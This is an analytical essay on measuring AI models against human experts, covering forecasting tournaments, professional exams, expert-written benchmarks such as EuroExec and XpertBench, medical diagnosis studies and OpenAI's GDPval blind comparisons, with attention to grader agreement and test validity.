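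Waters and Gobet describe a more recent test with similar results. In two tournaments, volunteer teams of social scientists (86 in the first, 120 in the second) forecast trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction over the following year. On average, they were no more accurate than simple calculations from past data or a sample of 802 members of the public. Scientists who had published on the topic did slightly better, but those who were more confident did not. The forecasts covered the pandemic, so social scientists might do better in calmer years.

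### When experts become good judges

The psychologist James Shanteau argued in 1992 that how good an expert can become depends largely on the task. He listed fields where researchers had found competent experts, including weather forecasting, livestock judging, chess and accountancy. A second list covered fields where experts had done badly, such as clinical psychology, personnel selection, parole decisions and stockbroking. Doctors, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists.

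The tasks that suited experts mostly concerned objects or physical processes rather than human behaviour, came up repeatedly and were fairly predictable. Experts received feedback on these tasks, could split them into parts and often had tools to help. People who do such work also expect to make some errors, which makes it easier to admit a mistake and learn from it.

Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes two camps. Psychologists who study judgement have mostly been sceptical of experts, while the "naturalistic" school of Gary Klein, who studied people such as fire commanders at work, has been more favourable. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a sceptic, expected to disagree on many points when they wrote a joint article in 2009, but found that they largely agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to be predictable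 and the expert has had a good chance to learn its regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The expert's own confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the intuition is right.

Both conditions have to hold. A roulette player gets immediate and accurate feedback after every spin, but the spins have no pattern to learn. Scans contain real signs of disease, but a radiologist may never find out what happened to the patient. Anaesthetists also work with regular physiology, but they see the effect of a dose within minutes, so Kahneman expected them to develop better intuitions than radiologists.

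The table applies the two conditions to five professions. For therapists, stock-pickers and political analysts, it follows Waters and Gobet.

| Profession and task | Regular environment | Feedback | Expected judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecaster, predicting tomorrow's rain | Yes | Within a day | Good |
| Radiologist, reading scans | Yes | Often late or missing | Mixed |
| Psychotherapist, predicting who will benefit from treatment | Weakly | Rare | Poor |
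| Stock-picker, trying to beat the market | Hardly | Few useful cases to learn from | Close to chance |
| Political analyst, predicting events years ahead | Hardly | Slow, with few similar cases | Close to chance |

The rows describe tasks rather than jobs because one job can include very different tasks. Kahneman thought that therapists might become skilled at conducting a session, since they see at once how a patient reacts to what they say. But Goldberg and colleagues followed 170 American therapists and found that their results got slightly worse over time. A patient's reaction during a session may be a poor guide to how he feels months later, so feedback can be quick without measuring the outcome that matters.

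Calling an environment irregular just because experts do badly in it risks circular reasoning. Comparing the experts with a formula partly guards against this. If an equation's predictions of job performance have a correlation of 0.32 with actual performance, and psychologists' predictions have a correlation of 0.15, the psychologists missed some regularity. If equations also predict poorly, the outcome may be unpredictable, or the right equation may not exist yet.

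Tetlock's later work also suggests that he and others had underestimated how much people could learn about politics. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner described people who did consistently well in a forecasting tournament with precise, mostly short-range questions. Tetlock called them superforecasters because of their measured accuracy rather than their job titles, so they are much closer to Ericsson's idea of an expert performer than the 284 professionals were.

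### Measuring skill without an answer key

Tetlock could score his experts' forecasts against later election results and growth figures, but no later event shows whether a magistrate's sentence or a teacher's grade was right. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out that the lack of a standard for checking answers is common in the fields where experts work, since people need experts where nobody can look up the answer.

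Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed a measure for such fields. They argued that a good judge must give different answers to different cases and similar answers to similar ones. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, combines the two:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

To calculate it, a researcher gives a judge several cases, each at least twice, ideally without the judge noticing the repeats. Discrimination is the variance of the judge's average answers across cases, multiplied by the number of times each case appears. Inconsistency is the average variance of the judge's repeated answers to the same case. Dividing discrimination by inconsistency gives the F-ratio from an analysis of variance.

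Suppose three doctors estimate the risk of heart failure for three patients. Each doctor sees each patient's file twice. The true risks, which the researcher doesn't know, are 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Doctor | First patient (20%) | Second patient (50%) | Third patient (80%) | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 24 | 48, 52 | 76, 80 | 196 |
| B | 10, 50 | 70, 30 | 50, 90 | 1 |
| C | 76, 80 | 48, 52 | 20, 24 | 196 |

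Doctor A's average answers are 22, 50 and 78, which have a variance of 784. Doubling this, because the doctor saw each case twice, gives a discrimination of 1,568. The two answers in each pair differ by 4 points, which gives a variance of 8. Dividing 1,568 by 8 gives a CWS of 196. Doctor B's averages are 30, 50 and 70, which give a discrimination of 800, but the two answers in each pair differ by 40 points, which gives a variance of 800. The CWS is therefore 1, about what a doctor who answered at random would get.

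Doctor C has the risks backwards and would send the sickest patient home, but gets the same score as doctor A. A doctor who judged every patient by an irrelevant feature, such as height, could also score very well. Weiss and Shanteau accept that CWS measures something necessary for expertise but not sufficient, so a low score is good evidence against a judge, but a high score does not show that the judge is right.

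Researchers have tested the CWS index on tasks with correct answers. They asked 12 experienced golfers to putt towards a target from different distances and calculated CWS from how far the ball travelled, ignoring where the target was. The golfers' ranking by CWS correlated at 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy. Among 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. The index therefore reflects skill to a fair degree, at least among people who are trying to do the task properly.

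CWS would be a poor way to compare people with language models. A developer can set a model to give nearly the same answer every time, which brings inconsistency close to zero and makes the index very large even if the answers are bad.

### How far experts agree

Shanteau collected figures on consistency from several professions in *What Does It Mean When Experts Disagree?* (2001). When weather forecasters judged the same cases twice, their answers correlated at 0.98, and different forecasters' answers correlated at 0.95. For clinical psychologists, the same two correlations were only 0.44 and 0.40. Each figure comes from a particular study and task, so it doesn't describe everything the profession does.

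A judge's consistency limits how accurate the judge can be. If a psychologist's repeated judgments of the same cases correlate at 0.44, the formula for unreliable measures implies that those judgments can't correlate with the truth at more than √0.44, or about 0.66, even if the outcome is measured perfectly. For the weather forecasters, the limit is 0.99.

The same formula helps show why experts disagree. Dividing the psychologists' agreement with one another by their agreement with themselves gives 0.40 / 0.44, or about 0.91. So they would have agreed closely if each had been consistent, and most of their disagreement was noise. Shanteau's figures for livestock judges are 0.50 with one another and 0.96 with themselves, a ratio of 0.52, so the judges seem to have had stable but different ideas of a good animal. They could all have high CWS scores even though they can't all be right.

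Averaging several opinions is a good way to reduce noise. If individual psychologists' judgements correlate at 0.40, the average judgements of two separate panels of five should correlate at about 0.77. In the golf study, the consensus was an even better guide than CWS. Researchers treated the average distance that the golfers hit the ball towards each target as the "right" answer, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.89 with true accuracy. But the golfers were all aiming at the same visible target and were reasonably good at hitting it.

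Consensus is less useful as an answer key for testing a model. Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 78% of the time. If a developer uses the majority's answers as the key, a model that is always right will score about 78%, while one that imitates the panel can score up to 100%. A model loses marks whenever it is right and the panel is wrong, so the test can't show that a model is better than the panel.

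A larger panel corrects for individual experts' mistakes only if those mistakes differ. Experts with the same training often make the same mistakes. A panel of older doctors, for example, might have unanimously endorsed preventive lidocaine for heart attacks even after trials had discredited it. Because they agreed, their answer key would have looked more trustworthy than one from a divided panel that included younger doctors.

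Disagreement also affects tests that ask experts to choose between two pieces of work, as *GDPval* did, because inconsistent choices make it harder to tell good work from bad. The developer should at least report how often the experts agree with one another and with their own earlier verdicts. If two experts agree on 75% of cases, a model that agrees with one of them on 75% may be as good as the other, or may just have learned the same habits.

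### Models against superforecasters

Forecasts can be checked against what eventually happens, so scoring them doesn't require experts to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If B is the average Brier score, the benchmark's index is 100 × (1 − √B). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always answers 50% scores 50.

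In October 2026, Harford reported forecasting scores of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and standard language models without special tuning scored just over 61. On this index, 68.9 corresponds to an average Brier score of about 0.097, and 62.8 to about 0.138. Harford points out that even superforecasters are much closer to guessing than to perfection.

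The AI systems caught up quickly. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters were still ahead by about a year of AI progress and expected parity in November 2026. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

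But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but both objections are sound.

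Another criticism of the benchmark is that models may copy the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. About half of the benchmark's overall score comes from questions taken from forecasting platforms, and the forecasters see the current price. In one earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that reliably beat the price. The superforecasters' median forecast and a Cassi system came closest. A tie between them on these questions is therefore weak evidence that the system has equally good judgement, because both could have achieved most of their accuracy by copying the price.

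The forecasting platform Metaculus has a better design for a direct comparison. It asks ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and many AI bots the same questions in the same period, and hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, the two groups shared 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. It picks the bots by their results on other questions, so they can't get onto the team through luck on the shared ones.

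Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest scores, published on 1 December. Negative scores mean that the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

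The scores compare the logarithms of the probabilities that each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, while a score of −0.3 means a probability 0.3% lower. The p-value for summer 2026 (0.935) implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team may still be ahead by a few points, but a gap as large as the one in mid-2025 is very unlikely. Good Judgment's remark that the Pros win these contests by a large margin is out of date.

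Individually, people still do better than bots, though by less than before. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring 2026, but only four did in the summer. Teams of bots also need careful selection, because all 274 bots together scored −12.1 in the summer, far worse than the best ten.

The spring results also show how much the scoring method matters. The Pros were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly tied. A developer who counted only wins would have concluded that the Pros were clearly ahead.

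Some bots have already overtaken most people in open forecasting competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to. He says people often rely on it because proper analysis would take too long, whereas a model can do a week of his research in half an hour.

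Good Judgment offers a counterexample from the US interest rate decision of September 2025. Beforehand, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market put the probability in the low 90s and an AI system put it below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but a correct forecast of 92% has a Brier score of only 0.0064, so one such case is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions, and asks how well this carries over to other kinds. One kind is conditional, such as how much a party's election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. If the party loses, the forecast can never be scored. Long-range forecasts can be scored, but only after years. If a model and a superforecaster each made a five-year forecast in 2026, their accuracy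 couldn't be compared until 2031. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved within about five months, so they don't test forecasts made years ahead, where Tetlock's experts did worst.

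## Exams and question sets given to models and professionals

Examiners can mark an exam the same day because the answers are already written, whereas forecasters may wait years to find out who was right. Thousands of people have also taken these exams, so a model's score can be compared with theirs. In 2023, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% on the bar exam for American lawyers. Whether such a score means the same for a model as for a person is a question of construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

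### What a licensing exam shows about doctors

American doctors have to pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and there is some evidence that patients do better when their doctors scored higher. *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (2024) compared the scores of 1,765 doctors with the outcomes of 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. For each standard deviation higher a doctor scored, a patient's odds of dying in hospital were about 5.5% lower, with a margin of error from 1% to 10%. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a critique on a medical education blog, points out that the researchers came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam.

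In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern for a later exam that certifies specialists in adult medicine. They studied 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within a week than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors didn't predict deaths.

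Neither study shows that exam knowledge itself saved the patients. Doctors who do well on the exam have usually learned practical skills too, and their scores may predict patients' results because of those skills or the diligence needed to acquire them. A language model may have only the knowledge, so the correlation among doctors is not evidence of how well a model with the same score would treat patients.

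Developers would need separate evidence that an exam predicts how well models perform in practice, and they often don't have it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and found that 45% did not address the relation between scores and clinical performance.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, tested whether models' answers on MedQA, a popular set of USMLE questions, predict their decisions about real patients. They matched each question with notes on ten real patients for whom a doctor had chosen the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but made the matching decision for only 28% of the patients. Llama 3 fell much less, from 54% to 48%. When GPT-4 had answered the exam question correctly, it made the right decision for 29% of the matching patients,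 so its exam answers barely predicted its decisions.

Across the seven models in the published results, accuracy on the exam and accuracy on the patients have a correlation of about −0.06, but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive. The models are also old, and GPT-4 often gave no answer when it read real notes. The notes would be harder for anyone because, unlike the exam, they didn't come with a choice of answers. No doctors attempted the same task, and a decision counted as correct if it matched the treating doctor's. The experiment is therefore more useful as a method for checking exams than as evidence about current models.

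### Assumptions that hold for people

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023) argues in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* that a model's exam scores can fail to reflect its wider ability because examiners rely on assumptions that are reasonable only for people. They assume that candidates haven't memorised huge amounts of text related to the questions, and that someone who answers one question correctly can also answer a very similar one.

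Neither assumption held for early models. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* describes a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had seen the older solutions in training. Mitchell took a business school exam question that ChatGPT had answered very well, wrote another that tested the same concept, and got an incoherent reply. She also describes a system that identified malignant skin tumours partly by whether the photograph included a ruler, a clue that a medical student would be unlikely to use.

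*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell's summary of her 2025 conference talk, adds evidence on why models get answers right. Her group asked people and three AI models to solve simple puzzles with coloured grids and state the rule behind each one. Of the puzzles they solved, people stated the intended rule for about 90% and the models for about 70%. She also warns that tests can underestimate models. Some models worked out the correct rule from an image but failed the puzzle because they misjudged the size of the grid.

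Individual examples like these go out of date quickly. One reader of the AI Snake Oil article tried Mitchell's reworded question on GPT-4, which answered it correctly every time. But Mitchell's main argument doesn't depend on any particular failure, because a model that always answers reworded questions correctly may still lack abilities that human candidates develop before they take the exam.

The main counterargument is that a high score still shows that a model has knowledge. If the questions are new and unpublished, a model can't pass by recalling old answers, so it must know the required facts or be able to work them out. AI Snake Oil accepts that models are good at subject knowledge, but objects that professional exams put too much weight on it and too little on practical skills. That is a good reason not to treat a model that passes the bar exam as a lawyer. But knowledge still matters,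 because a doctor who has never heard of a drug interaction won't look for it. A good exam score is therefore evidence that a model meets one requirement of the job.

The number of correct answers is better evidence of how much a model knows than its rank among other candidates. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez questioned OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. Tech Brew (2024) reports that when he compared the same score with those of candidates at a recent July sitting, GPT-4 ranked at the 69th percentile overall and about the 48th on the essays. GPT-4 knew as much law in both comparisons, but it ranked lower in the second because the other candidates were better.

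### GPQA's specialists and outsiders

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions published in 2023, was meant to measure knowledge that a clever outsider can't easily look up. Specialists wrote multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field then answered them, as did skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. On GPQA Diamond, the version that developers usually report, people who had or were working towards a PhD in the field scored 81% and the outsiders scored 22%, according to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group.

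The researchers chose questions for the Diamond set partly because most outsiders had got them wrong, which is why the outsiders scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The 59-point gap therefore overstates how much better specialists would do on science questions in general.

OpenAI later recruited its own PhD-level specialists, who scored 70%. A model that scored 75% would have beaten them but lost to the earlier group of experts. By 2025, leading models had outscored both groups. *XpertBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites GPQA as an exam-style test that models quickly saturate, meaning they score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. GPQA remains good evidence that models have specialist scientific knowledge, but it can't show whether they can choose a research question or run an experiment.

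### EuroExec and the experts who knew the checklist

Much professional work has no single correct answer that an examiner could write in advance. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) tested models on such work. Their company, Sovrano AI, used CVs and interviews to choose 47 people with European business experience. These experts wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover. Two experts graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. The grading took more than 4,000 hours.

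The researchers counted a question as solved if the answer averaged at least 3 out of 5 on a rubric of five general qualities, such as reasoning and knowledge of the local market, and met at least 60% of the checklist. Human experts solved 92.4% of the questions. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%.

The human and model figures cover different sets of questions, because the experts wrote answers to only 33 of the 413. The table compares the experts with the two best models on those 33.

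| | Solved | Rubric (out of 5) | Checklist met | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Fable 5 | 39.4% | 4.04 | 54.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 3.80 | 51.0% | 6.1% |

On the same questions, the experts' lead over Fable 5 grows from about 36 points to 53. But the experts had written the questions they answered, along with the checklists. They beat Fable 5 by 40 percentage points on the checklist but by only 0.29 points on the rubric. Almost all the difference in the share of questions solved therefore comes from the checklist, which gave them an unfair advantage.

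One published example shows how large this advantage could be. The task was to write a one-page memo on whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy. The checklist required a breakdown of investment over five years, a comparison of labour costs with and without the expansion, and a discussion of the political risk from job cuts, none of which appeared in the question. A supervisory board might well want all three, but another experienced executive might not have guessed that the question's author wanted them. The two graders gave one model's memo 2 and 1.5 points out of 8.

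The rankings are stronger evidence than the checklist scores that the experts wrote better answers. Graders ranked the expert's answer above those of six models 74% of the time, and they didn't need a checklist to form a preference. They had already graded the same answers with the checklist, though, so it may have influenced their rankings. A fairer test would have asked experts to answer questions someone else had written.

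The choice of questions also worked against the models. Before accepting a question, the researchers had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answer it and another model grade the answer. If Haiku met more than 60% of the checklist on average, the question's writer had to revise the question or the checklist. Writers needed about 30 attempts on average. This process removed questions that a weak model could answer well, but not ones that experts would find hard. Fable 5's score of 56.9% therefore doesn't estimate how many of an executive's ordinary questions it could handle.

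Fable 5 met 61.9% of the checklist on average across all 413 questions, so many of its answers were probably close to the 60% pass mark. A slightly higher or lower pass mark could change its result considerably but would hardly affect the experts, at 94.9%.

### Human and AI graders

The EuroExec graders often disagreed about individual answers. Two experts' rubric scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.29, and their checklist scores at 0.52. For local knowledge in the grocery memo, one grader gave 4 out of 5 and the other gave 1. Averaging the two rubric scores raises reliability only to about 0.45. The models' overall averages are much more dependable, because errors on individual answers largely cancel out over hundreds of questions.

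Arnal and colleagues also had an AI model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, grade all the models' answers. Its rankings of the answers agreed with those of individual experts more than the experts' rankings agreed with one another. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.47 to 0.51 between the AI grader and individual experts, and 0.34 to 0.43 between pairs of experts.

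The researchers dismiss this as an artefact, because the AI grader exaggerated the differences between models. It gave Fable 5 an average rubric score of 4.54, compared with 4.14 from the experts, and gave the weakest model, Mistral Large, 2.72, compared with 3.04. But Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the answers, so exaggerating the differences wouldn't raise it. A more likely explanation is that the AI grader applied the criteria more consistently than any one person did.

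The AI grader put the six models in the same order as the experts did, so it would have been good enough for ranking them. It would be less suitable for deciding how many answers pass. For example, it found that GPT-5.5 met 51% of the checklist, while the experts found 58%. The researchers don't report how it would have graded the human answers, so it's unclear whether it would have scored them higher than the models' answers.

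### XpertBench has no expert score

XpertBench, which ByteDance released in April 2026, is larger than EuroExec and covers more professions. More than 1,000 experts, each with at least three years of practical experience, contributed to 1,346 tasks in fields such as law, finance, education and medicine. They supplied a reference answer for each task. An AI model used that answer to draft a grading rubric, which experts then revised. Most rubrics contain 15 to 40 points with different weights.

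Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 66.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 64.8%. Each score is the weighted share of rubric points that the model's answers met on 245 of the tasks, so 66.2% doesn't mean that Claude completed two-thirds of the tasks to a professional standard.

Liu and colleagues describe the results as evidence of a significant "expert-gap", but they report no score for any expert attempting the tasks. Experts wrote the tasks, reference answers and rubrics, and graded some answers from an older model. An expert who had never seen the rubric might score 95%, or might score 60% and do worse than Claude. The researchers also selected tasks that were hard for current models. A score of 66% is therefore useful for comparing models, but not for measuring how far they are from human experts.

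Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, using one expert-graded example for each task. Its verdicts agreed with experts' verdicts 52 percentage points more often than they contradicted them, which means 76% agreement if there were no ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 38% when it attempted the tasks itself, though checking an answer against a list of specific points is easier than writing the answer.

The rubrics may also contain mistakes. The paper's education example pairs a task to write a dialogue between Confucius and Socrates about death with a rubric for a lesson on reading digital clocks. The error is probably in the appendix rather than in the test.

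### Medical cases with and without the usual resources

In some medical comparisons, doctors took the same test as the model. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary and has to ask for each further finding or test result. Another AI model has the case file and reveals only what the participant asks for. The researchers also added up the cost of the tests.

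King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that Microsoft's system had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The comparison group of 21 generalists averaged about 20%, working without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools. Microsoft imposed these limits to measure unaided human performance, but a generalist with a difficult case would normally look things up and consult a specialist.

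*Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that a peer-reviewed version appeared in October 2026, again with simulated cases. The system diagnosed 83% of the cases, according to *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (Fox News, 2026). Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes it as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, down from four times in the earlier version. If both figures refer to the same comparison, the physicians scored at most about 41%. The system's score hardly changed between the two versions, so its advantage must have shrunk mostly because the physicians scored higher.

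In the newest study under realistic conditions, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026, *Science*) randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital and compared second opinions from OpenAI's o1, an AI model from 2024, with those from expert physicians. The model had only the health records available at each stage, from the patient's arrival to admission to hospital (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026).

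Brodeur and colleagues compared o1 with two physicians on 76 patient visits. When patients had just arrived, o1 gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, while the physicians did so in 55% and 50%. With 76 patients, each of these figures has a margin of error of about 11 points. Once the records contained more information, o1 reached 82% and the physicians 70% and 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two physicians are also far too few to represent the profession, and one scored nine points higher than the other on the later diagnoses.

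Ericsson's criterion of a representative task helps compare the two studies. Both used standardised cases that could be scored, though someone has to judge whether a diagnosis is close enough to count as correct. The studies test different parts of the job.

The Microsoft cases measure one part of a doctor's skill well, because participants have to decide what to ask and which tests to order. But doctors publish such cases because they are unusual. None of the patients are healthy, so a system that suspects a rare disease in everyone would not lose marks. Generalists are also the wrong comparison for cases they would normally refer to a specialist.

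The Boston patients are much closer to a hospital's ordinary work, and the model had to cope with messy records. But nurses and doctors had already questioned and examined the patients and decided what to write down, so the model didn't have to gather any of the information. The study therefore measures how well a model can give a second opinion from someone else's notes, which is useful but only one part of emergency medicine.

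### Placing models on a scale of human ability

Each of these tests has its own scoring system, so their results are hard to combine. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed a method, closely related to the Epoch Capabilities Index, that puts models and benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. In its basic form, the predicted score is

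score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit higher should score 73%. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to this scale. It collected human scores from published benchmarks, sorted them into groups, and treated each group as if it were another model.

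| Human group | Estimated capability | Comparable model |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Passed in late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5 (2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | None in the data |

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the database. The lab extended the trend among leading models and forecasts that they will reach the top-performer level in October 2027, with a range from May 2027 to March 2028.

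The human data are too limited to support such exact figures, and the lab acknowledges that most groups have only two to four scores. In the main analysis, the top-performer level is based on two people with very different skills: the best player on a geography benchmark and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the skilled generalist's scores comes from a single computer science student. The domain expert's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, is an estimate by the test's creators rather than a measurement. One of the expert committee's two scores is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not a score on the tasks.

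The scale also assumes that a single ability explains performance on every test. This assumption holds fairly well for people, since someone who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost always answer a common-sense question, but models can solve the hard problem and fail the easy one. When the lab included all 38 benchmarks, the average human ranked above the domain expert, because ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests that models found hard. The lab removed eight such benchmarks to get the order in the table.

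Removing them was justified, but the results now apply only to technical and scientific questions. The lab warns that a model at the "domain expert" level can't necessarily replace an expert at work, because benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context and long projects. The scale does show that models have moved quickly from easy technical questions to ones that specialists find hard. Its human labels, such as "domain expert", are much less reliable, because they depend on the same assumption as a licensing exam, that anyone who can answer the difficult questions can also do the rest of the job.

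## Blind comparisons of finished work

In a blind comparison, a model and a professional complete the same task, and another professional from the same occupation picks the better result without knowing which is which. Unlike an exam question, which covers a small part of a job, the comparison uses a whole piece of work and doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what a good answer contains.

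OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues, October 2025), the best-known study of this kind, reported that the best model matched or beat professionals in 47.6% of comparisons. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best AI system could complete only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. Both studies used real paid work and tested several of the same models.

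### How GDPval works

OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within them it chose the occupations that have the highest total wages and are done mostly on a computer. It counted an occupation as computer-based if an AI model classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital. Workers in the 44 occupations it chose, who include lawyers, nurses and software developers, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

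OpenAI then recruited experienced professionals, at least five per occupation, and accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. The recruits wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Reviewers read each task five times on average, and one reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that a colleague could complete the task with the information provided.

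OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the 2025 results come from these tasks. Each model attempted every task three times. Three professionals compared each attempt with the human deliverable, so each model's score is based on 1,980 comparisons. The graders saw the request, the files and the unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their choices. Graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they worked on a task.

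Blind comparison suits work that has no single correct answer. Two accountants may disagree about whether a report deserves seven or eight out of ten but still agree that it is better than another. A preference also has no maximum score, so the test can still distinguish between models after they overtake people. But the result is only relative, so a model can win with poor work if the professional's is worse.

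### Results in 2025

The 47.6% is the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and includes ties. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 39.0%, and its older model GPT-4o scored 12.5%. Because ties count in full, a model that equals professionals would score above 50%, the figure readers often treat as parity. If graders call a tie in a tenth of comparisons, two equally good workers will each score 55%.

Graders often disagreed. OpenAI scored each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Agreement between human graders averaged 71%. Two graders who tossed coins would average 50%, so 71% is slightly less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, whose agreement with human graders averaged 66%. Its agreement with them was lower on work from OpenAI's stronger models, which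 fits earlier evidence that models grade their own output more favourably.

OpenAI asked other professionals to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's, to find out how bad the losses were. They rated about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They considered another 26% unfit for use and 48% acceptable but worse than the human's. In the remaining 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version.

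GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly one in 55 of all its deliverables was catastrophic. The paper gives no such ratings for the human deliverables, so it's unclear how much safer the professionals' work was. The 23% also can't simply be added to GPT-5's score, because nobody re-examined its wins, and some of those would presumably have been reversed too.

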